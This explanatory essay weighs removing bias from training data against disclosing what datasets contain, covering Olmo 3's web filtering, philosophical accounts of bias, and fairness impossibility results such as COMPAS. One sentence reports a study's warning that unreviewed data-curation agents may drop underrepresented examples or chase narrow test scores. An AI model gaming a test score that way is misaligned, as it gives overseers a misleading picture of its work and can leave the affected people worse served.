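# Removing bias from training data, or disclosing what the data contain

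## Training data, removal and disclosure

Training data are the text, images or records from which a machine learning model learns. A data team selects, filters, labels and releases the data, and other people use them to build models that screen job applicants, answer medical questions or flag abusive posts. Models pick up the patterns in their data, including patterns that many people consider unjust. Some researchers therefore want the data team to remove bias before release. Bias here means a systematic departure from some standard of what is correct, fair or representative. Others reply that "unbiased" has no meaning until someone picks the standard, and that no single team should pick it for everyone. They would rather have the team describe the data and let users choose.

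Much of this argument depends on what data teams actually do, which outsiders seldom see.

### How a dataset is made

Many large text datasets begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. Few developers explain in detail what they do with such material. One that does is the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (2025), its technical report on an open language model, describes the filtering step by step, with counts.

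Suppose a neighbourhood clinic puts up a page of questions and answers about contraception, in informal English. Before a model can learn from the page, Common Crawl's software has to find it, and the clinic must not have opted out. The Olmo team took 104 crawls, running from mid-2013 to December 2024, so a page that went up in January 2025 is already too late. Software then stripped each page down to its text. That left 252.6 billion documents, which went through these filters:

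| Filter | What it removes | Share of starting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Pages whose address contains a word on a blocklist | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves heavily | 12.5% |
| Line cleaning | Documents with almost nothing left once lines such as "read more..." are gone | 2.8% |
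| Language | Documents that score below 0.65 for English | 2.4% |
| Sentence checks | Documents with fewer than five sentences, or too many odd ones | 3.7% |

Together the filters discard about 85% of the documents. People wrote each rule, though no one could read that many pages. The clinic's web address might contain a banned word, and because the Olmo team took its word lists from two earlier datasets, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, people working on a different project chose that word. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* that RefinedWeb's makers had warned about similar blocklists, which check the words on the page and can throw out legal and medical text by mistake.

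To filter pages by language, a program estimates the probability that a page is in English, and a person sets the cutoff. The cutoff was 0.99 for C4, a web dataset from 2020, and 0.5 for Dolma, an earlier Allen Institute dataset. If the Olmo detector gives the clinic's page 0.6, the page fails at Olmo's cutoff but would pass at Dolma's. Albalak and colleagues point out that detectors are biased against the dialects of minority groups, such as African-American Vernacular English, and that a lower cutoff offsets some of that bias but lets in more non-English text.

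The next step is deduplication. If other sites copied the clinic's page word for word, the software keeps one arbitrary copy. Among near-copies, it keeps the most recent. Together with a further pass that cuts repeated passages, this reduces the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A text that hundreds of sites copied then counts the same as one that nobody copied. The Olmo team regards the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, and knowingly discarded it to control later which texts to repeat.

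Software then sorts the remaining text into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. The quality tiers come from a classifier trained on samples of good and ordinary text. For the good samples, the team chose mostly conversations with AI assistants, plus ELI5, a collection of plain answers to people's questions. "Quality" here therefore means resemblance to these samples. A page of questions and answers about a clinic would probably score higher than a patient's poem about it.

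Image datasets have often relied on people for labelling. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes how about 49,000 crowd workers in 167 countries labelled ImageNet, a collection of photographs that shaped a decade of computer vision. The workers judged whether a picture matched a category, but they did not choose the categories. The best-known version has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are dog breeds and three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

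The last step is to decide how much of each topic to use. The Olmo team trained many small models on different mixtures, scored them on a set of tests, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average score. That mixture greatly increased the share of science and software pages. Tests that emphasised mathematics, coding or question answering led to other mixtures, so the choice of tests largely determines the contents. The team also used quality ratings to decide how often pages appear. In one example it gives, the bottom 40% of a topic is left out and the top 5% appears seven times. The clinic's page could be left out, included once or repeated up to seven times. The final training set includes about 3.15 billion web documents, and the institute released a reconstruction of it for others to inspect and use.

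AI systems are starting to take over some of these decisions. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) presents a system that develops its own rules for cleaning pretraining data, which a model learns from in its first and broadest stage of training. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tests AI agents that choose training examples, and warns that without review such agents may drop underrepresented examples or focus on raising narrow test scores. People still choose the score that the agents try to improve, at least for now.

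### The two aims

The Olmo team deleted data almost entirely for reasons of quality or cost. Removal, the practice in dispute, covers only changes made to a dataset to reduce bias, whether by deleting, adding, reweighting or relabelling items. A team might delete pages full of slurs, add photographs of darker-skinned faces, count the records of a small group more heavily, or swap "he" and "she" in sentences about jobs. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that build on data, states the aim: historical biases must be "actively mitigated rather than passively learned".

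There are good reasons for the data team to remove bias before releasing a dataset. Its work comes first, so one repair can reach every model later built on the data. Most of the people whom the data describe, or whom a model's decisions affect, never see the dataset and cannot protect themselves. Downstream users, who train or deploy models on data that others made, may lack the skill or incentive to fix a problem. Releasing data with a known defect is also a choice, just as removing the defect would be.

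Disclosure means making facts about a dataset available to people outside the data team. One argument for disclosure is that the same dataset can have different uses. Deleting abusive messages helps a company building a reading tutor for children, but deprives a company building an abuse detector of the examples it needs. A team that keeps the messages and describes them can serve both. Users who receive only the filtered version also can't easily restore what was deleted. Gao and colleagues took this approach with *The Pile* (2021), a large text dataset whose worrying contents they preferred to document rather than eliminate. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of hate speech datasets, want curators to document their own value judgements as well.

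A team can both remove bias from training data and disclose what the data contain, and *AI Application Operations* calls for organisations to document historical biases as well as mitigate them. The two aims conflict when deleting material would take away a choice that a user could reasonably want to make, or when keeping it would expose someone to harm that disclosure would not prevent.

### How the dispute arose

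Programmers were already using the slogan "garbage in, garbage out" in the 1950s. It fits simple cases where someone enters a wrong figure, a right one exists, and nobody objects to the correction. "Bias in, bias out" applies the same idea to data about people, where people often dispute what the right figure is. *Datasets* calls both slogans too weak for another reason, which is that a dataset also determines which problem practitioners end up solving, and there is "no simple answer" to what makes data good for what purpose.

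*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) surveys criticism of many of the field's standard datasets. Removal seems a natural response to some of the faults it describes. Face datasets contained too few darker-skinned people, and photographs of everyday objects came overwhelmingly from Western countries. A dataset for detecting toxic comments associated words for queer identities with the label "toxic". Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found millions of pictures of people in ImageNet with offensive labels, including racial slurs, and their findings led to the removal of a large part of the dataset. An audit by Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu led to the complete withdrawal of another image dataset, TinyImages.

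Adding or deleting data would not fix some other faults in the survey. One group trained a model to predict sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and a later audit found that the model had learned to spot stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation. A better balance of photographs would not have made the task sound. Labels can also be unstable. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet by its original procedure, they got a measurably different dataset, largely because the result depends on how many labellers must agree before a label counts. Withdrawing a dataset does not always stop its use. Duke University's surveillance footage of people on its campus, collected without their consent, went offline in June 2019, but copies still circulated and researchers went on using them.

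Paullada and colleagues conclude that techniques for changing data help only where the dataset represents a well-designed task, and they call for more careful documentation. The survey therefore supports disclosure, but it also includes several cases in which removal succeeded, although late.

Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) argued in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that every dataset about people reflects some world-view, and that curation is therefore "a political act of curating a world-view". People who favour disclosure often reason this way, but the three researchers concluded that curators should deliberately design datasets around the ideas of race, gender and class that an AI system ought to carry forward, and should involve the people it affects. The premise that curation is political does not by itself show whether to curate less or to curate openly with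 the people affected.

### Five complaints about removal

The same short paper raises almost every current objection to removing bias from training data: data collection "can never be objective", at least from the standpoint of feminism or critical race studies; whether a system is biased depends on the definition of bias; eliminating bias is "often provably impossible"; unbiased data would not be enough for unbiased AI; and it matters who does the curating. These objections make up several distinct arguments, which need different kinds of support.

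The goal of removing bias is *incoherent* if no data could count as unbiased under any definition, just as nobody can take a photograph from no position. To establish this, a critic has to show that the concept of unbiased data is itself faulty. A list of biased datasets, however long, would not be enough, because an unbiased dataset could still be possible.

Calling the goal of unbiased data *underspecified* is a much weaker claim. A set of portraits of nurses, for example, could match the proportions of men and women who now work as nurses, or it could show equal numbers. Both goals make sense. A critic who shows that "unbiased" leaves this choice open has shown that the data team must name a norm, which the team can do.

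Once there is a norm, the goal may still be *infeasible*. At one document a second, a single reader would need about 300 years to get through Olmo's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents, and faster programs make mistakes. This objection depends on scale, tools and money, so it can be true one year and false a few years later. The phrase "provably impossible" suggests something more permanent, but Leavy and colleagues rely on a theorem by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who proved that three definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in rare cases. A team can still satisfy one of the three, and the theorem concerns the risk scores a model produces, not the data it learned from.

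Removal is *ineffective* if the team meets its norm and the model is still biased, perhaps because bias enters again in later training or through how people use the model. Testing this requires experiments that compare a model trained on the original data with one trained on the changed data. Leavy and colleagues grant that changing the data has reduced bias in the resulting system in narrowly defined contexts, so removal is not always ineffective.

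The last complaint is that removal is *illegitimate* because the wrong people decide. Measurement can't settle this, because the dispute is over who has the authority to set a standard that will affect millions of people who never agreed to it. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the charge that removal is ineffective. If changing the data makes no difference to the model, the data team has imposed its values on hardly anyone. A critic who makes both complaints has to argue that removal works in some cases and fails in others, and explain which are which. Data teams have a similar problem, since naming a norm addresses underspecification but raises the question of who gave them the right to name it.

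### What makes a goal tractable

Advocates of disclosure often call it more tractable than removing bias. A goal is tractable in this sense if a team can reach it with the means available and someone can check whether they have. Deleting exact copies is tractable because a computer can find them by comparing short numerical fingerprints of the texts, and anyone with the data can repeat the comparison. "Remove all bias" is not tractable, because nobody can say what the finished state would look like. "Show equal numbers of male and female nurses" is easily tractable, but it may still be a bad goal for some purposes, since tractability has no bearing on whether a goal is worth pursuing.

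Disclosure requirements must also be possible to check and possible to meet. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared the public documents for 41 language model releases with 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining, which shows that such requirements can be checked. The releases met an average of 8.9 requirements, and none met all 24. Even the 14 releases whose developers share substantial code and data resources met only between 14 and 18. Low scores may reflect unwillingness more than inability, since a company usually knows which sources it used even if it doesn't disclose them. But no release met the requirement on overlap between training data and test questions, which takes real work to measure.

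Comparisons between the two aims often set an ideal, unbiased data, against a checklist, such as publishing 24 facts about a dataset, and this makes removing bias look hopeless. A fairer comparison would match the checklist with a specific change to the data, such as the equal numbers of nurses, and match unbiased data with the ideal of disclosure, a user who understands the dataset and chooses well as a result. Whether disclosure achieves that is much harder to check than whether a document exists.

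## What it means to call data biased

Changing a dataset removes bias only if the dataset was biased, and people use the word "bias" to mean several things. It came into English in the 1570s from a ball game. According to Combatting Bias, a project at the Huygens Institute in the Netherlands, players used balls weighted on one side, which curved as they rolled. The weighting was not a defect, because the curve was part of the game. Later the word came to mean a leaning of the mind and then, especially in legal settings, a prejudice. People still use it both neutrally and as an accusation, and the two main philosophical accounts of bias differ over which use to start from.

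### Bias as departure from a norm

Thomas Kelly's *Bias* (2022) defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, which he calls the norm-theoretic account. The norm can be moral, such as treating people with respect, or it can concern belief, such as following the evidence. The departure must be systematic, so random error doesn't count. A referee who gives fouls more or less at random is incompetent, but one whose mistakes keep favouring the home team is biased. The norm must also be genuine, meaning that it has real authority. If a court's custom is to punish foreigners more harshly, a judge who always ignores it departs from it systematically but isn't biased.

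Kelly applies the account to coins, samples and data as well as to people. He adds that a whole can be biased even when none of its parts are. Every photograph in a dataset may accurately show someone's kitchen, but if nearly all the kitchens are in Europe, the dataset gives a biased picture of kitchens worldwide.

The account helps explain why people so often accuse each other of bias. Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) writes in *Varieties of Bias*, a review of philosophical theories, that people judge themselves by their own norms, so they usually find no bias. They apply the same norms to others, who may not share them. A data team that checks its dataset against its own idea of good data is likely to find little bias, even if outsiders would find more.

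However, not every systematic error seems to be a bias. Johnson's example is someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Similarly, if scanning software turns every "rn" in a dataset into "m", so that "modern" becomes "modem", the text departs systematically from the correct spelling, but few people would call it biased. Kelly accepts that his account differs from ordinary usage at the margins, because he wants to sharpen the part of the word's meaning that is most useful for theory.

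### Bias as a way to settle open questions

Louise Antony and Johnson start from a neutral use of the word "biased." A coin bent into a slightly concave shape lands more often with the hollow side up, and Antony (2022) observes in *The Importance of Being Partial* that there is nothing wrong with that. Stage magicians entertain people with biased coins, but it is wrong to use one to bet against people who think it is fair.

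Any limited body of evidence fits more than one conclusion, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Antony and Johnson's functional account defines a bias as whatever leads a reasoner to settle on one of those conclusions over the others.

Johnson illustrates this with two shaded circles on a page, one of which looks like a bump and the other like a hollow. The eye receives only a flat pattern of light and dark, which at least three scenes could have produced: a bump on the left and a hollow on the right, the reverse, or flat ink. The visual system settles on one by assuming that light comes from above, so a circle that is bright at the top looks like a bump. Viewers don't notice this assumption, and it took vision research to reveal it. It works well for people because the sun is overhead. For a deep-sea creature whose light usually came from below, the opposite assumption would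 work better, and the circles would look reversed. Because the printed page is flat, the assumption produces an illusion there.

Johnson argues that social bias works in a similar way. She imagines three evaluators who each reject Mary, an applicant to graduate school in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Ms. O believes in equality, but an unconscious association makes Mary seem less suitable to her, for reasons she doesn't put into words and couldn't defend. MatGPT is a program that learned from records of which past students went on to successful careers. It measures how closely Mary resembles the successful ones, most of whom were men. All three go from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", but only Mr. T does so through an explicit belief, so someone who looked only for prejudiced beliefs would miss Ms. O and MatGPT.

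On Kelly's account, the evaluators are biased if they ignore Mary's excellent grades or fail to respect women, which shows what is wrong with them. The functional account doesn't show this by itself, because the step from "woman" to "unsuitable" has the same form as the step from "bright at the top" to "bump".

Antony argues that bad biases are ordinary tendencies at work in a bad environment. People readily agree that "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do, and generalising like this from a few striking cases is usually harmless. But when people do it with an unfamiliar religious or ethnic group, a few crimes can lead them to form a belief about everyone in the group. Antony would change the environment rather than remove the tendencies, because nobody could learn much without them.

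Antony also describes a problem for anyone who rejects impartiality as an ideal, which she calls the "Bias Paradox". Feminist critics argued that all human knowledge is partial, but they also criticised scholarship for male bias. If nobody can or should be impartial, it is unclear what was wrong with the male scholars' partiality. People who declare that all data are biased face the same problem. Unless they have some way to tell a harmful dataset from a harmless one, they have no basis for complaining about any particular dataset.

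### Whether "bias" can be neutral

Kelly also allows for a non-pejorative sense of "bias". A bent coin is biased because it departs from the standard set by a fair coin, but calling it biased criticises nobody. He connects the positive and negative uses through the norm of treating like cases alike. In an old philosophical story, a donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A donkey that always went left would treat like cases differently, and so might seem biased, but it would survive. Kelly concludes that "treat like cases alike" is not always a genuine norm. Johnson thinks the two accounts agree here, since nothing about the bales settles which one to eat.

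Selim Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly relies on that sense to defend his account against counterexamples. He also uses it to answer sceptics about the external world, while conceding that people are biased against sceptical hypotheses. Berker argues that distinguishing the pejorative from the non-pejorative sense doesn't help Kelly with either the counterexamples or the sceptics. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly explains what he takes non-pejorative biases to be and resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

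If Berker is right, "all data are biased" criticizes every dataset, and a team that only wants to report that its text is mostly English should call it "skewed". If Kelly is right, the team can call its data biased without admitting a fault, but readers have to work out which sense the team means. Statisticians routinely call a method biased without blaming anyone, so it is hard to treat the neutral use as a simple mistake.

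In the same reply Kelly disputes the functional account, arguing that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. Johnson had already discussed one such case, which she credits Kelly with raising. Someone with confirmation bias may cling to a belief despite overwhelming evidence against it, so there is no open question for the bias to settle. She suggests that such a bias may have evolved from capacities for handling inconclusive evidence, even if it now operates where the evidence is clear. But she grants that it is hard to say which problems those capacities evolved to solve, and until someone can, her suggestion is difficult to test.

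### Five senses in machine learning

People who build models use "bias" in at least five senses. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) discusses universities that use past students' records to predict which students will succeed, and such data can illustrate all five.

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Inductive bias | The model works on the assumption that students with similar records will do about equally well. |
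| Statistical bias | The university estimates the year's top mark from a random sample of students, which on average gives too low a figure. |
| Unrepresentative sampling | Staff hand out a survey of students' needs at the counselling service and miss students who never go there. |
| Measurement error | The measure of success includes teachers' informal impressions, which favour some students over others. |
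| Injustice recorded accurately | The records show, correctly, that minority students did worse at a university whose racism held them back. |

Inductive bias belongs to the learner, not the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in a later survey by Gordon and DesJardins). He argued in 1980 that a program can't generalise without it.

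A small case shows why Mitchell was right. Suppose the university knows three yes-or-no facts about each student: whether they took advanced mathematics, whether they have a job and whether they live on campus. That makes eight kinds of student and 256 (2⁸) possible rules that predict success or failure for each kind. Suppose the records cover five of the kinds, and students of the same kind always had the same result. Eight rules then fit the records perfectly, one for each way of filling in the three missing kinds. For any missing kind, four of those rules predict success and four predict failure. A program that required only a perfect fit would have no basis for predicting the results of the missing kinds. It would also need a preference for some rules over others, such as those that use only one of the three facts, and that preference can't come from the records.

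Statistical bias is the average of a method's estimates over many repeated samples, minus the true value. Suppose three students have marks of 60, 70 and 80, and someone estimates the top mark by picking two students at random and taking the higher mark. The three possible pairs give 70, 80 and 80, which average about 76.7. The true top mark is 80, so the method has a bias of about −3.3, even though every mark is correct and every student was equally likely to be picked.

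The other three senses concern the data, and each requires a different repair. If a sample leaves people out, the team can collect data on them. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a face dataset built from downloaded pictures of celebrities. A model trained on it will probably work less well on groups that are rare among celebrities, and adding photographs of other people would help.

More data of the same kind won't correct a bad measurement. Teachers' impressions may favour one of two students who did equally well, and the records will then show a difference in performance that didn't exist. Fazelpour and Danks warn that decisions based on such records can create new biases as well as continue old ones. They also note that even with careful measurement, the university would have no results for the applicants it rejected, so its records would still reflect its own past decisions.

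When records correctly describe an injustice, better sampling and measurement would only make the description more exact. Johnson considers this the most persistent source of bias in algorithms, because the engineer seems to be doing nothing wrong. She adds a fourth evaluator to Mary's story, Dr. R, who looks only at test scores and deliberately avoids learning an applicant's sex. Mary's scores are poor, so Dr. R rejects her. Johnson argues that if women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Dr. R's procedure may still be biased against women. Kelly similarly argues in a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, that people can be biased because of their social environment even when their own thinking is impeccable. On both accounts, a data team can't fully answer a charge of bias by showing that its records are accurate.

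Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact, relative to some norm or standard. The type of bias depends on the type of standard, so a prediction can be statistically biased, morally biased, both or neither. The definition carries over easily to data and, unlike Kelly's, doesn't require the norm to be genuine. Two people can therefore agree that a dataset departs from equal numbers of men and women while disagreeing about whether equal numbers matter. Inductive bias differs from the other four senses because someone can identify a program's preference for simple rules without comparing it with any standard of what is correct or fair.

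Bias in this sense also depends on how people use the data. Suppose a university predicts students' success, which it measures by first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. The university may turn away people who would have done well by their second year if it uses the predictions to decide admissions, but those students may benefit if it uses the same predictions to offer extra help.

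### What removing bias could mean

On the functional account, removing all bias would end learning. The program with eight equally good rules, for example, could not choose among them. Some critics argue that removing bias from training data is hopeless because it aims to eliminate something every learner needs. But this argument uses "bias" in two senses. Learners need inductive bias, while a team that adds darker-skinned faces to a dataset is correcting an unrepresentative sample, and the program that learns from the new photographs has as many built-in assumptions as before.

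The functional account gives data teams a reason for caution, because the same bias can arise in more than one way. In Johnson's example, the assumption that men are dangerous might come from an unconscious belief about what men are essentially like, which argument could change, or from a habit of perception, which might need repeated exposure to counterexamples. Removing one can leave the other in place. Similarly, in a machine learning system, a programmer might write a biased rule, or harmless rules might produce the same result from biased data. Johnson classes changes to training data with the remedies that are easier to carry out but often short-lived. Changing the society that the data describe is harder, but the effects last longer.

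On the norm-theoretic account, removing bias makes sense once the team names a norm, such as equal numbers of men and women in a set of nurse portraits. The objection that removing bias is an incoherent goal then fails, at least for goals like this one.

Naming the norm matters most when the records are accurate. Fazelpour and Danks describe techniques that adjust historical data to reflect what should, ethically, have happened. For example, a university might raise the recorded success of students it had treated unfairly. The adjusted records would be less biased by a moral standard but more biased as a description of what happened. A team that reported only that it had "removed bias" would leave out the second effect.

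### How often researchers define the term

Researchers often don't name the norm. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed ten years of papers on bias in AI systems and language models and found that 155 of 189 (82%) did not define "bias" for their own context. Ghosh and Wilson chose the 189 by hand in January 2025 from a pool of 727, keeping work on biases that concern human identity or opinion. The pool contained 208 papers from a keyword search of titles and abstracts in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 19 from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and the first 250 search results from each of two general AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. Because they took only the first results from the two general conferences, the percentage may not hold for the whole field.

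Of the 155 papers counted as leaving bias undefined, 61 gave examples instead of a definition, such as a translation program that assumes doctors are men. The other 94 treated bias only mathematically. Ghosh and Wilson count these as undefined because a formula doesn't show what is wrong with a high score. But a formula does contain a standard. One paper measured gender bias in a set of images as the difference in the number of pictures of each gender, so a perfect score requires equal numbers. By that measure, a set of nurse portraits that matched the gender ratio of the actual workforce would be biased. The paper therefore had a norm in Fazelpour and Danks's sense, although readers had to infer it from the formula.

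Convenience seems to have shaped what researchers measured. Of the 189 papers, 151 covered gender, and 138 of those considered only men and women. A common explanation was that datasets with gender labels were easy to find and that most had only two labels.

Ghosh and Wilson also object to the assumption that bias is always bad. They imagine a model that decides who gets flu vaccinations first and puts older adults ahead of younger ones, and children ahead of adolescents. This could be called age bias, but ignoring age would be unfair to older people and young children, who probably face a greater risk from flu. On the functional account, the model has a good bias, while on Kelly's account it needn't be biased at all. If the genuine norm is to vaccinate people in order of risk, the model follows it, and a model that ignored age would depart from it.

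## Whether unbiased data can be defined

A data team can remove bias once it has named a norm, but many people who call for unbiased data never name one. Some critics conclude that the phrase "unbiased data" is empty. Their argument has four premises:

1. Data are unbiased only relative to a norm.
2. Several defensible norms apply to the same data.
3. These norms conflict, so data that satisfy one violate another.
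4. Nothing in the data shows which norm to use.

If all four are true, a team that promises "unbiased" data and states no norm has not yet named a goal.

### A thousand photographs of chief executives

Suppose a data team has 1,000 photographs of chief executives, 150 of which show women, and wants to remove gender bias by deleting as few photographs as it can. (All figures here are invented.) A researcher studying who runs companies wants the set to match actual executives, 10% of whom are women. An investor who suspects boards pass over good candidates wants it to match the pool of qualified managers, 40% of whom are women. A company building an image generator wants equal numbers of men and women, so that a request for "a chief executive" doesn't nearly always produce an image of a man.

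| Norm | Photographs to delete | Photographs left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% women, like actual executives | about 56 women | 944 |
| 40% women, like qualified managers | 625 men | 375 |
| Equal numbers | 700 men | 300 |

The original set has too many women by the researcher's norm and too few by the other two. If the team removes 56 women, the set will meet the researcher's norm but fall further short of the other two.

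A formula for bias still requires someone to choose a reference population first. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines representativeness bias as divergence from a "known or assumed reference population". It measures the divergence by multiplying each group's share of the dataset by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the group's share of the population, then adding up the results. Zero means a perfect match. Against the researcher's norm, the photographs score 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90), or about 0.012. They score 0.149 against the pool of managers and 0.270 against equal numbers.

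People who measure bias in models face the same choice. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), which tests whether language models favour some countries over others, calls it essential to define an unbiased state first. One test uses a country's actual voting record as that state. Another, in which models write headlines about countries, uses a neutral headline. A neutral headline about a country that has just invaded its neighbour would pass the second test but might be poor reporting.

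However, the argument doesn't apply to all data. Thermometer readings should match the temperature, and nobody proposes a rival norm for them. Different norms can also call for the same data. If women made up half of all executives and half of all qualified managers, all three people would ask for the same photographs. Norms conflict mainly over data about people, when what exists differs from what someone thinks should exist.

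### Two kinds of representative sample

The term "representative" also has several meanings, so asking for a representative sample does not avoid the choice. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) starts from six uses of the term that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found in 1979. Two of these often conflict in machine learning. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it can cover the population, with enough of every kind of person whatever their proportions. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to a miniature (some used both). About 9% simply asserted that their data were representative.

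Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared miniature and coverage samples using US census data from California. They drew samples of 31,306 people, trained a model on each to predict income, and tested the models on other Californians. The miniature matched the state's population by age, sex and race. The main coverage sample favoured people with rare combinations of traits.

| Training sample | Prediction error | Gap between White and Native American people |
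|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 |
| Coverage | 0.8321 | 0.1637 |

The miniature gave more accurate predictions overall, while the coverage sample gave a smaller gap between the predicted incomes of a large group and one that makes up 0.9% of the data, so neither sample is less biased in every respect.

*Representation Bias in Data* (2022), another survey, contrasts measures that require groups to have similar counts with measures of coverage, which require only enough examples of each group. Coverage gives a fourth answer for the photographs of executives. If 100 photographs of women are enough to train a model, the team doesn't need to delete anything.

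For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset meant to be fair. Nearly all of them said that fairness depends on context. One counted more than two dozen definitions of fairness in the literature. Another had found that making a dataset more diverse in one respect, such as race, geography or time of day, made it less diverse in another.

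### People and their records

Some disagreements about norms come from disagreement about what records show. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the traits a decision-maker cares about (the construct space) from the recorded features (the observed space). A college may care about intelligence, success at school and grit, but it has only an IQ score, a grade average and questionnaire answers. Since the college can't observe the traits, it has to assume something about how they relate to the records.

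The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that records accurately reflect people's traits, so people with similar records have similar traits. The "we're all equal" assumption is that groups are alike in these traits, so any difference between their records comes from a fault in the recording.

Suppose one group of applicants averages 1,200 on an admissions test and another averages 1,100, and a data team adds 100 points to every score in the second group. If the groups are equal in the ability the test is meant to measure, the team has corrected a faulty record. If the original scores were accurate, the team has made the data less accurate, and an applicant from the second group who scored 1,120 now ranks above one from the first who scored 1,200. Friedler and colleagues prove more generally that methods that guarantee a good outcome under one of these assumptions can produce unfair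 or discriminatory decisions under the other. They also class several methods that change the training data as attempts to reconstruct hidden traits, such as ability, on the assumption that groups are equal. A team that uses one of these methods to clean its data is therefore also making an assumption about the people the data describe.

The data can't show which assumption is right, because both are compatible with the same scores. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use medical images to argue more generally that opposing accounts of what caused the data can fit any training dataset equally well. Suppose a disease appears more often among the Black patients in a collection of scans. The scans would look the same whether unequal access to healthcare produced the difference or the difference is real and lasting. If unequal access produced it,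 a model shouldn't rely on it, but if it is real and lasting, a model that ignores it will miss cases.

Evidence from outside the dataset can help. A college could admit some applicants with low scores and see how they do, and a hospital could find out who was never scanned. But Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from something like a bad neighbourhood school. Measurement can't refute this reading, because it is a view about what people should be held responsible for.

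### Fairness measures that clash

Some norms conflict even when one person wants them all. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because equal proportions of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

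Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true, and that under common conditions one leads to the other. Four quantities are tied together in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
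- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk.

Suppose a program rates the risk of reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 80% of the people it rates high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and it misses 20% of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.2). In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The program catches 400 of them, and since these must be 80% of everyone it rates high risk, it also flags 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.20. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2. The program catches 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 0.05. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group,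 even though PPV and FNR are the same in both.

In the Florida records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping a high-risk rating equally predictive for both groups, the program would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Leavy and colleagues base the phrase "provably impossible" on a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that among people with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend in each group. The second requires reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for non-reoffenders. The paper proves that all three can hold only if the groups reoffend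 at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly.

A little algebra shows why. Call the average score of reoffenders y and that of non-reoffenders x, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If one group's base rate is 0.5, x equals 1 − y. If the other's is 0.2, x equals a quarter of 1 − y. Both equations hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0.

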